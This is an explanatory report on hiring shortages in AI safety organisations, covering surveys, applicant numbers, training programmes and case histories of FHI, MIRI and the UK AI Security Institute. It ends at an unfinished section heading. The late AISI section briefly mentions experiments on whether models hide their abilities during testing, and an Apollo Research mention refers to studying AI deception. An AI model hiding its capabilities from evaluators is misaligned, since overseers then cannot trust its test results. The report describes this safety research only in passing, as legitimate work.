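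Zurek counts research managers among senior research posts, while MATS counts them as Amplifiers, which makes the surveys look more contradictory than they are. Research managers can take over some of a senior researcher's supervision, but usually not the scientific judgement. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who helped to produce both of its reports, told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the low-hanging fruit of field-building. He was talking about what the field could most easily fix, so senior researchers could still be scarcer.

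### How far to trust the answers

None of these surveys drew a random sample, and most had fewer than 40 respondents. Many respondents answered quickly. Those at the 2024 leaders' meeting had 30 minutes for a long questionnaire, and several said their answers might change with more thought. Justen and colleagues warned that their results showed the views of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism happened to know well.

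There are also fewer independent sources than surveys. 80,000 Hours ran four of the surveys and is the only source for the grantmaker's survey, and MATS ran two. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported Kidd's view that the field lacked research managers and executives, and added that other leaders had said similar things. Zurek warned that much of the published material comes from a few people and organisations. Zurek's review also relies partly on unpublished evidence, including five interviews with senior operations staff.

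Nearly everyone who ran a survey also offers a service meant to ease the shortage they reported. 80,000 Hours advises people on changing careers and lists vacancies. BlueDot's article ends by promoting its free 30-hour course. In April 2026, people who run training programmes reported, after talking to about 30 leaders, that the hardest posts to fill were not in research. They advertised a new residency for generalists in the same article. They may all still be right, since people who see a shortage may well start a programme to deal with it. The late 2025 finding that employers can't absorb the newcomers they already have is a little more credible, because it goes against the interest of its publisher, a fellowship that trains newcomers.

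A bigger problem is that the surveys recorded how hard employers said posts were to fill, and nobody measured the difficulty itself. "Hard to fill" could mean that a post stayed empty for a year, that the best candidate turned it down, or that the employer hired someone in a month and was disappointed. The difficulty also depends on what the employer requires. A chief of staff who must already know the field, have run a growing organisation and accept a nonprofit salary will be hard to find anywhere. Advertised vacancies give a partial check. In *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), 46% of the 69 posts open in June 2026 had senior titles, though these included research posts.

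These answers show at most that employers have wanted more managers than they could find, on and off, since 2017. They don't show whether a chief of staff is harder to hire than a senior researcher, because no published survey has both asked the same employers to compare the two and reported the counts.

### What employers expect AI to change

The interviews in late 2025 are the best source on how employers expect AI to affect hiring. Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS that how they worked had completely changed in three years, and that AI agents were starting to build whole software features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

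Employers therefore expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). They expected research taste, strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Most of the technical organisations also thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the Iterators' daily work.

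MATS gave no separate forecast for operations, but similar reasoning applies to much of that work. Answering the shared mailbox, booking rooms, chasing invoices and drafting a standard contract are routine tasks that a junior employee does from instructions. If AI agents can do them reliably, an organisation of 20 people might need one experienced operations manager and no assistants. This would reduce the number of operations posts without making the senior ones easier to fill. It might make them harder to fill in the long run, because assistants are the people who later become operations managers.

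Routine recruitment work, such as reading thousands of applications, isn't always easy to hand over to AI. According to Zurek, people who run fellowships are usually very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, and some use it only to reject the most obvious mismatches. Their evidence is anecdotal, and they may change their minds as models improve.

80,000 Hours argued in a January 2026 article that AI makes managers more valuable. As organisations delegate more to AI, they will rely more on experienced managers to check the output, teach colleagues to use the tools and coordinate teams of humans and AI systems, according to the article. The organisers of the generalist residency add that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, which would leave organisations with plenty of results but too few people to turn them into projects, policies and public statements.

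This argument is stronger for some posts than others. A chief of staff who deals with funders, or a communications lead whom journalists trust, would probably gain from more research to work with. It is less clear that people managers would, since the demand that MATS found in 2024 came from the number of researchers who needed managing. If AI agents did the work of 40 of those 50 Iterators, the remaining ten would need one or two managers instead of ten. Checking the agents' work would still take scientific judgement, so it would fall mainly to senior researchers. Automation could then ease the shortage of managers and worsen the shortage of senior researchers. The two people who interviewed employers in 2026 also pointed out that researchers with less routine work might move into management.

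Employers' forecasts have no real track record yet. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later. When a reader asked how well the report on those interviews had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. He thought its three types were still sound but the emphasis had shifted, and he suggested revisiting the new predictions in two years.

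## Hiring records on applicants, vacancies and training places

Hiring records are a check on what employers say about shortages. If suitable people are scarce, an advertised post should attract few of them, stay open for months, or go to someone the employer had doubts about. Organisations in the field seldom publish these records. Most of the available figures are recruiters' recollections, and the rest come from a count of vacancies and some lists of training programmes.

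### The operations bottleneck of 2018

In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, Todd and Duda (2018) argued that operations management was among the highest-impact work in the movement and in organisations trying to reduce existential risk. Their employer, 80,000 Hours, followed this with podcasts promoting operations work that June and July. Evjen, the executive director of EA Norway, wrote that local groups like EA Norway were eager to help fill the gap, but that it was still unclear what a "talent gap" meant for the people trying to fill one.

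By 2020 operations jobs had become competitive. In a note on its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours reported that more people in the movement wanted to work in operations and that employers were finding it easier to hire from outside it. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, and there were fewer openings. It still recommended the career and expected the need to continue. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, written around the start of 2021 by someone a year into the work, gives similar reasons why people had stopped discussing the bottleneck. Only a few jobs opened each year in a movement of more than 10,000 people, and applicants needed a backup plan.

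Around January 2022, someone who worked in policy asked on the movement's online forum whether the note was wrong. They had spoken to senior people at three or more organisations and thought the shortage was worse than ever. One recruiter replied that they had never noticed a shortage. A job advertised around 2018 had drawn at least 50 applications worth looking at, and operations jobs now regularly drew more than 100. Highly skilled candidates per round had risen from two or three to about ten. But the recruiter noted that the earlier and later figures came from different organisations, both of which hired entirely remotely.

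Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy had the opposite impression. Over the previous year, this person had received more requests for referrals for operations posts than for any other kind, and could easily think of more than ten organisations or projects that were struggling to hire. Another person, who had worked in operations at a university AI research centre, scored the need for different posts from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an organisation would pay a $20,000 bonus to get the person. Junior project managers scored 5, chief operating officers 7 and people managers 8. Chiefs of staff and personal assistants, grouped together, scored 9.

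After reading the other answers, the recruiter accepted that many organisations probably were struggling. Much of the remaining disagreement was about which jobs counted as operations. The questioner mainly meant people who could go on to run an organisation, and the recruiter readily agreed that founders and executives were much harder to find than good junior staff.

The 2018 shortage therefore seems to have eased within about two years, at least for ordinary operations posts, and to have returned for some posts once organisations started growing quickly. It's hard to tell how much the 80,000 Hours campaign helped. More people wanted the jobs, but there were also fewer vacancies, which would have made the posts more competitive anyway.

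### Applicants per post in 2026

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, published *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* in April 2026. Kairos is a nonprofit that runs SPAR, a large research mentoring programme, and supports university AI safety groups. Constellation hosts AI safety researchers and organisations at its offices in Berkeley. They reported that research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research posts often drew hundreds of applications, but only zero to five people met the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence.

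Kairos and Constellation didn't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission to disclose the results of recent hiring rounds. The non-research posts they chose were mainly posts at field-building, technical and policy nonprofits that required more context than a BlueDot course provides. This leaves out most accountants and payroll staff, so the range of zero to five describes the posts most likely to be hard to fill.

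Some employers found more good candidates. The two interviewers for *AI safety is maturing* later spoke to seven more organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special projects post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

| Period | Posts | Applications per post | Candidates rated highly |
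| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2018 | Remote operations posts | 50 or more worth looking at | 2 or 3 |
| About January 2022 | Remote operations posts at a different organisation | More than 100 | About 10 |
| 2026 | Non-research posts that need context, according to Kairos and Constellation | Hundreds | 0 to 5 |
| 2026 | Research posts, according to Kairos and Constellation | Not given | Dozens |
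| 2026 | One hiring manager's rounds | Not given | At least 20 |

The last column mixes standards, since an applicant with a strong CV can still do badly in a test. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly poorly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A recruiter had met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their own CVs. A hiring round could easily start with 20 promising people and end with two or three, and the employer could honestly report either number.

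AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts on 17 June 2026 at eight AI safety organisations, the ones whose hiring systems publish data that software can read. Nearly half had senior titles. Only 6%, or about four posts, counted as early-career, which meant that the title included a word like "intern" or "junior" or that the employer asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 adverts stated a minimum level of experience, and the median of those minimums was four years.

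These figures include research posts and come from a single day. They don't distinguish a post open since January from one advertised that morning, so they can't show whether senior posts take longer to fill. They do suggest that junior candidates who can't find an opening aren't simply looking in the wrong places.

### Places on training programmes

Kairos and Constellation also estimated that about 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, partly by extrapolating from figures up to late 2024. They estimated that seven programmes for other kinds of work would take about 300. These are Tarbell for journalists, Frame for communicators, Horizon and Talos for policy work in the US and the EU, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab for founders, and Pathfinder for students who run university AI safety groups.

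None of the seven is for operations staff. Most Pathfinder fellows still intend to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and a few field-building places at Constellation's Astra fellowship together produced only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year who then got jobs.

On these figures, non-research work as a whole gets its share of training places. There is about one non-research place for every seven or eight research places, while the April 2026 workforce estimate, also from Kairos and Constellation, has very roughly one person in non-research work for every ten researchers. However, the 300 places include some for journalists and policy staff, whom the workforce estimate may leave out. The gap is in operations and programme management, for which there was almost no training before the summer of 2026.

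More training places wouldn't necessarily produce enough good candidates. Zurek reported in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. So research programmes also have too many applicants and too few acceptable ones, even with 20 fellowships.

### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation set up the Generator Residency to give generalists some of what fellowships give researchers. It ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026 and paid $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project proposals, then carried out a project with a budget and a mentor. Some could continue for another three months. The organisers planned for 15 to 30 people, and 27 came.

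According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, some residents did the kind of job that employers say they can't fill. One was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and worked mostly on recruiting. Another was chief of staff to the head of a team at Constellation. A third interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that new managers typically get no training, and started a workshop series on managing people. Two residents organised a three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.

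Going by the project descriptions, at least 15 of the 27 spent much of their time recruiting, training or placing other people. This work could help if the field mainly lacks ways for people to enter it, but it doesn't fill many vacancies directly. A reader of *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, an essay about the field's treatment of newcomers, had heard people compare AI safety to a pyramid scheme, in which the easiest way to get paid is to bring in more people. The reader didn't think anyone was acting in bad faith, but worried that the staff of large training schemes were losing touch with the work they were training people for.

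The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted work would have a full-time job within 12 months of finishing, so nobody can judge the programme by that target before August 2027. Kairos (2026) called the first cohort successful in an advert for someone to lead the residency, but gave no figures. Neither organiser seems to have published how many people applied or how many residents have found jobs. Even a high placement rate would be hard to interpret, because the organisers chose the residents from a larger pool and some might have found jobs anyway.

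Others have started similar programmes since April. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders. Early-career generalists founded Gen Stream, a small London programme, partly because Generator is in the US and runs once a year. Gen Stream warns applicants that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

### Candidates' experience

*AI safety is maturing* also reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who had entered the field or were trying to. They had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as technology, law, government and communications. Thirteen described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

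Most of those interviewed had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including several interviews with leaders, a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know their earlier work. Seven people came to feel they couldn't keep going, and five started their own projects.

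The interviewers roughly estimated how much time candidates spend applying for one post. If 500 people each spend four hours on an application, the 499 unsuccessful ones spend 1,996 hours in total. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-written and take almost no effort, the other 50 people spend about 200 hours.

Most of the 18 interviewees got in touch after the pair's first article, which was about problems with hiring. People who had moved into the field easily had less reason to reply, so the interviews probably make the move look harder than it usually is.

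*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one attempt in more detail. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project. In that time Marais redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses, and went to a conference where people said these skills were needed. By June Marais had some promising leads but no contract. One reader replied that if demand for generalists were really so high, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job.

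Some people do enter AI safety from other careers. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes how a former school principal found a full-time post in the field within about a year. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement for a panel in May 2026, lists the people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI systems. She previously worked in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's civil service.

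The panel's audience included people the Generator Residency had just rejected. They wanted to know how recruiters could be so short of talent and still so selective. The panellists advised them on how to stand out, which may help one candidate beat another but doesn't explain why employers reject so many.

### Shortage or selectivity

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) argued that employers who can reject hundreds of good applicants are selective, not short of people. An employer with 300 good candidates picks whoever needs the least supervision, and strong credentials stop making a difference. Nick compared this with technology companies during the pandemic, which needed staff so badly that they hired imperfect candidates and trained them. If AI risk organisations believed their own warnings about the next five or ten years, they would presumably do the same.

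Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two reasons why employers and applicants see different things. Applicants with great credentials often don't fit the post, which may need a lot of context and particular skills. Organisations may also lack the managers to absorb more people, even when a problem needs them. Barnes thought Nick underestimated how hard it is to coordinate a larger staff.

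Nick replied that in that case organisations are short of management capacity, and asked why funders don't spend more on middle managers and training. This seems right, so the two agree more than they first appear to. Barnes's second point explains why organisations turn away good researchers and junior staff, but not why they would turn away a good manager, who would make it easier to hire everyone else.

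The comparison with technology companies is weaker because, as a commenter pointed out, Google had nearly 50,000 staff in 2013 and could take more risk with each hire. In an organisation of ten, one bad hire is a tenth of the staff, and the leader may spend months dealing with it. Small organisations can still grow fast. Kairos went from three people to 12 between January and about September 2026, and after receiving a $50 million grant it planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. One reader warned that it should be ready to fire some people if it grew too quickly.

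The fit argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose 500 people apply for a post, and one in five has enough experience, one in five knows the field well and one in five does well in the work test. If these qualities are unrelated, four applicants have all three. If the employer stops asking for knowledge of the field, 20 qualify. The real number with all three would probably be lower than four, because the people who know the field best tend to be young and so have less experience. Employers and applicants can therefore both be right when employers say that almost nobody meets their requirements and applicants say that the requirements cause the scarcity. Whether to call this a shortage depends on whether a new hire needs all three qualities on the first day.

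Low pay explains less of the difficulty in hiring than it used to. Around 2021, operations jobs at nonprofits paid less than similar jobs in business and had low status, and talented graduates often went to companies like McKinsey or Google instead. Kairos offered $80,000 to $130,000 when hiring its third employee, and $90,000 to $150,000 in a later advert. Its 2026 range for generalists was $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The bottom of the range rose by about 30%, as we'd expect if Kairos found hiring difficult, although it also had much more money by then. Since posts now attract hundreds of applicants, pay could only be a serious obstacle for people who earn far more elsewhere, and they may be the experienced managers organisations most want.

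The recruiter who found ten strong candidates per round thought remote hiring was probably the main reason, because most in-person jobs were in very expensive cities. But the recruiter's organisation worked on several causes, so it could also hire people with no interest in AI, which may have helped as much as remote work did. In-person work tests that last several days also exclude people who can't get a visa or time off.

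There is better evidence that employers screen too narrowly. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were supposed to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Commenters also challenged Zurek's view that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. One pointed to environmental, labour and religious movements, which have spent decades organising people. Zurek accepted that such people exist but said employers have no obvious place to look for them, since their job titles rarely mention field-building. Employers could at least search for community organisers, so the problem sounds more like difficulty recruiting people than a lack of them.

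Employers rely on referrals partly because their adverts don't work. Ben West, who hires generalists, told one of Marais's readers that the person he wants is hard to describe in an advert. He said that calling a post "senior" puts off talented young people, asking for a "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests applicants' confidence, and requiring experience in a particular job excludes people who could learn it. Trusted colleagues understand what he wants, but relying on them keeps him from hiring outside his circle. Kairos offered $5,000 for a successful referral when it advertised for a generalist. An employer who hires through referrals may fill a post quickly but never find out whether an open search would have found someone better.

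Generalists lack the kind of career ladder researchers have, which should affect junior people most. Generalists used to prove themselves by starting their own projects, but Kairos and Constellation think this has become harder as the field has filled with established organisations. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which sorted programmes by stage in August 2026, puts Generator and Gen Stream at the stage of a first mentored project. The more advanced programmes it lists are mostly for researchers, policy specialists and founders. A better ladder would eventually produce more senior managers, but probably not in time to fill the posts open now.

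Senior people are still scarce. The 2022 forum thread and the 2026 accounts both describe chiefs of staff and executives as much harder to find than junior staff, although employers had hired ordinary operations staff successfully in between. Zurek had heard that employers usually have to choose between juniors who share the mission and seniors who don't. The interviews with experienced professionals suggest that some seniors do share it, since at least three people gave up stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. Such candidates seem to lack mostly context and contacts, which an organisation could provide if somebody there had time to train them.

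## Case histories of research organisations and their administration

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in April 2024, left an unusually full record of how administration can help or hinder research. Sandberg, who worked there from 2006, wrote its final report and describes it as an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published seven months after the closure, also reports complaints about the institute.

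### Research with little administration

FHI did a great deal of research before it had much administration. Between November 2005 and July 2007, its team of four produced 40 journal papers (about ten each), 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg recalls that the team held few planning meetings and gave little weight to structure or hierarchy.

The count probably overstates the institute's productivity a little. Some of the papers were presumably under way before it opened, and others probably came from the less relevant work it did to fund itself. FHI could also rely on another Oxford centre, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The two shared offices, and someone from the Uehiro Centre had helped to set up FHI.

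Still, a full-time operations manager would have had little to do with only four people to support. A good fundraiser might have helped more by finding money for the topics the researchers cared about most.

### What the project managers did

As FHI grew, its project managers took on much of the fundraising. Project managers at academic institutes write grant applications and arrange conferences, so they need to understand the research. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who helped hire and manage FHI's operations staff, told 80,000 Hours that a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year from research councils and trusts. The researchers would probably have won some of that money anyway, but would have had to write the applications themselves.

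Sandberg recalls that most of the really successful operations people also joined in the institute's discussions and helped to write papers. One project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, played a key role in setting up CSER at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director.

Universities find it hard to attract skilled operations staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh told 80,000 Hours that a project manager in a university needs roughly the same skills as one in business, but that university pay scales are fixed. FHI got around this by finding people who cared about its work. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. According to Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time.

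Bostrom told these stories to praise his administrators, but they also show that FHI had too few of them. When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty that housed FHI lent it a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours.

### How the faculty's rules limited research

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its hiring and grants went through the faculty's administration. One FHI administrator invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, this comes to about 15 hours. People presumably remembered this grant because it was unusually bad, so we can't infer from it how long a normal one took.

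The faculty's limits mattered more as FHI became richer. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it remained unspent, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI had money and plenty of applicants, although it often found their interests too narrow. Administration seems to have limited FHI's research output more than funding did.

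The clearest example of lost work is a COVID-19 forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day during the first wave. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn about a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit's team wanted to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Without the administrative obstacle, governments would probably have had the extra forecasts, though they might have ignored them.

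According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the faculty occasionally agreed to exceptions.

A freeze was especially damaging because FHI employed researchers on short contracts. Oxford made it almost impossible to fire anyone, so FHI gave researchers contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. This let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates, but FHI had to keep recruiting. If it had 30 researchers on three-year contracts, for example, ten contracts would end each year and about seven of those researchers would leave. Without replacements, FHI would lose almost a quarter of its researchers in the first year.

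GovAI, which had grown into FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen from a peak of around 40 to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Oxford's side

The university has said little in public. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided as a result to close FHI, whose important contribution it recognised. Bostrom says it told him it was closing the institute because it didn't have the operational capacity to manage it. The two sides therefore seem to agree that the faculty couldn't cope with FHI, which had become larger than the faculty, but they disagree about the motive. Every former member of staff Ough spoke to believed that the faculty meant its restrictions to throttle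 FHI's work. The faculty's chair, who took over in 2018, declined to comment.

FHI had also annoyed its hosts for years. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying a monthly charge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been one of FHI's administrators, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He was running CSER by 2018, so the friction seems to have begun well before the freeze.

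Some staff also blamed Bostrom's management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thinks set FHI back administratively by about a year.

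In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he couldn't contact his colleagues. They wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but the university refused to discuss it with anyone except the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work. He says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

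### What might have saved FHI

Sandberg thinks FHI should have put more effort into university politics and found people who could explain FHI and the university to each other. He also thinks it needed to replace its informal structure as it grew, and somewhat failed to. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, an online discussion of the closure, includes a comparison with a fish that outgrows its hole and must either face predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

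FHI lacked a senior manager with the authority and patience to deal with the faculty. More operations staff of the usual kind probably wouldn't have saved it, because they could only prepare paperwork that somebody in the faculty then had to process. FHI's senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. None of this happened, partly because they valued their connection with Oxford.

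The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. This suggests that the faculty could accept such an institute, though Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. GovAI did well after leaving Oxford and called 2025 its most productive research year yet. It might have done well there too, because interest in AI policy was rising quickly, but it could hardly have grown as much under a hiring freeze. Bostrom wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020.

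The field lost less than FHI did, because many of FHI's researchers now work at AI companies, in government or at other research organisations. Some of them might have left FHI anyway.

### Doing the administration outside the university

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that hires people and buys things for university groups more quickly than university administration does. One of its early managers, Kyle Scott, had started as a personal assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

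BERI can save time because the university doesn't have to be the employer or the buyer. Suppose a university group wants a programmer for six months. The university would normally have to accept the grant, approve the post, advertise it, fit it into a pay scale and put the new employee on its payroll. Instead, the group can tell BERI what it needs, and BERI signs the contract and pays the programmer, who works with the researchers. Buying equipment is simpler still, since BERI can pay the supplier without going through the university's purchasing system.

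Kulveit's forecasting project seems to have been a good candidate for this kind of help. A funder had offered the money, the engineers were outsiders, and the obstacle was getting the grant through the university. If the funder had paid an organisation like BERI, the engineers could have started without a contract from Oxford. Ough doesn't say whether anyone tried this.

How much BERI helps depends on how the university would have handled the same request. If it would have hired the programmer three months later, BERI saves three months, which matters a lot in a pandemic but less in a five-year project. If the university would have refused, BERI makes the work possible. A group that already has quick administrators gains very little.

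BERI also can't appoint a professor or award a doctorate, and it couldn't have renewed the contracts of FHI's staff. A faculty that already considers a group uncooperative may dislike it when the group hires people through an outside charity. BERI is therefore most useful for short or urgent work, and it can't replace a decent relationship with the university.

### The claim that researchers spend 95% of their time on research

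The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has never had to deal with a university's rules. According to 80,000 Hours' 2018 guide to operations work, MIRI's researchers spent more than 95% of their working time on research, and its operations team made this possible. The guide gives no source or method for the figure. Two contributors to the guide worked in operations at MIRI, so the figure may well be their estimate.

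In a 40-hour week, 5% is two hours, which would have to cover expenses, hiring, performance reviews and any meeting that wasn't about research. This is possible at a nonprofit with no students to teach, particularly if "research" includes reading and talking to colleagues. But nobody seems to have recorded how the researchers spent their weeks.

Even if the figure is right, we can't tell from it alone how much the operations team added, because that depends on how much time the researchers would have spent on research without the team. If they would have spent 80% of their time on it, the team added the equivalent of 1.5 researchers for every ten. If they would have spent 90%, the gain was only 0.5, which might be less than the working time of the operations staff themselves. MIRI could also have paid outside firms to do some of the work. But a count of researchers' hours leaves out the things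 operations staff do that researchers wouldn't have done at all, such as preparing for an audit.

The 95% claim is therefore best read as describing what a good operations team aims for. University researchers would probably see a bigger change from such a team, since Sandberg and his colleagues had far more administration to deal with.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Operations staff can also change the field directly. The usual example is a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the conference took tremendous effort, most of which needed operational skills. He thought it had "really got the ball rolling" for work on AI safety and strategy, and was probably more important than any single piece of recent research.

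Snyder-Beattie worked at FHI, so he wasn't praising his own event, but he was trying to persuade people to take operations jobs and gave no details of what the conference had changed. Sandberg also calls the conference influential. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute made its first round of grants, which included $1.8 million for FHI's researchers.

But the field was already attracting attention before the Puerto Rico conference. In 2014 Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book about the dangers of AI, which Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised. FHI had also brought researchers together at a conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke, and at others in 2012 and 2013. Without Puerto Rico, some of the same people would probably have met elsewhere, and some of the money would have arrived anyway. The conference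 may have brought these meetings and funding forward by a year or two, which would still be a large effect for one event.

The organising is also hard to separate from everything else that makes a conference work. A commercial events company could have booked the hotel and the flights, but deciding whom to invite, persuading them to come and planning sessions in which they would talk frankly took knowledge of the field and a good reputation. The conference needed both kinds of work, but the second was probably harder to replace. One famous success is also weak evidence about the average conference, because few people write about the ones that changed nothing.

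### Fast growth inside a government department

The AI Security Institute (AISI), like FHI, had to recruit under the rules of a much older institution, but its hosts wanted it to grow. An older page from the institute listed over 30 technical staff, and a more recent one lists more than 100, with funding of £66 million a year.

Civil service hiring normally requires fair and open competition. This was a problem for AISI because AI specialists often expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can allow exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. AISI approached the Commission in 2024. Its parent department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and needed skills that didn't exist elsewhere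 in government.

AISI and the Commission tried out what they called class approvals. The Commission specified which types of post AISI could fill this way and how it had to choose people, including through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then hire a small number of people on those terms, as exceptions to open competition. It reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it kept to the terms and later raised the number of exceptions it could make. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

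AISI took on extra reporting in return for faster hiring. Somebody had to write the business case, redesign the interviews and keep the Commission informed. This work is fairly dull, but it can make a large difference to a research team. FHI's staff also wanted to hire quickly, but they had no comparable agreement with their faculty.

Other accounts suggest that this took a while to work. In an early progress report, the AI Security Institute mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without describing them. Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, writes that friction with government fell in many ways during his two years there as research director and then chief scientist. He thinks people who get results with a little freedom tend to be given more freedom. Irving was about to leave when he wrote this, but he had some reason to be positive because he was staying on as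 an adviser and encouraging others to apply.

Without class approvals, AISI would probably have hired similar people more slowly and lost some of them to companies. The Commission doesn't say how many people AISI hired this way or how much time it saved, and it has an interest in showing that its rules are flexible. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite lower salaries, but the evidence it links to is the Commission's own article, so this isn't separate confirmation.

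AISI had other advantages that FHI lacked. The prime minister's office supported it, and AI companies let it test their models before release, which many researchers would find attractive. It also promises researchers extensive operational support on its careers page. A well-run hiring process would have achieved less without these advantages.

Faster hiring also didn't solve the problem of pay. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), recruiting was still difficult in May 2026. Staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work at the lab.

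It's harder to tell how much research the growth has produced. Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) gave a total of more than 30 by the end of 2025. That is at least 15 more in about 13 months, so the number of models tested per year may not have changed much. The work on each model probably changed more, since Beaumont describes deeper tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks, a new benchmark for early signs of self-replication, and experiments on whether models hide their abilities during testing. A bigger team could do more of this work, but the number of models it tests also depends on how many the companies release and agree to share.

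## Studies of management and paperwork outside the field

Former FHI staff say that their Oxford faculty's rules held back research, which is a judgement about what would have happened under other rules. The claim that an operations team gave MIRI's researchers more time is also a judgement, about what would have happened without the team. No evidence from inside the field compares similar research teams with and without a manager or administrator. Economists have made closer comparisons in factories, a service company and universities, and American universities have surveyed how much time their scientists lose to paperwork.

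Support staff could raise research output by taking over paperwork, so that researchers spend more hours on research. They could also help researchers use those hours better by training them, keeping projects moving and choosing which projects to pursue. Timesheets can show whether researchers spend more hours on research, but it is harder to check whether they use those hours better, because somebody has to judge whether the research was worth doing.

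### How much time paperwork takes

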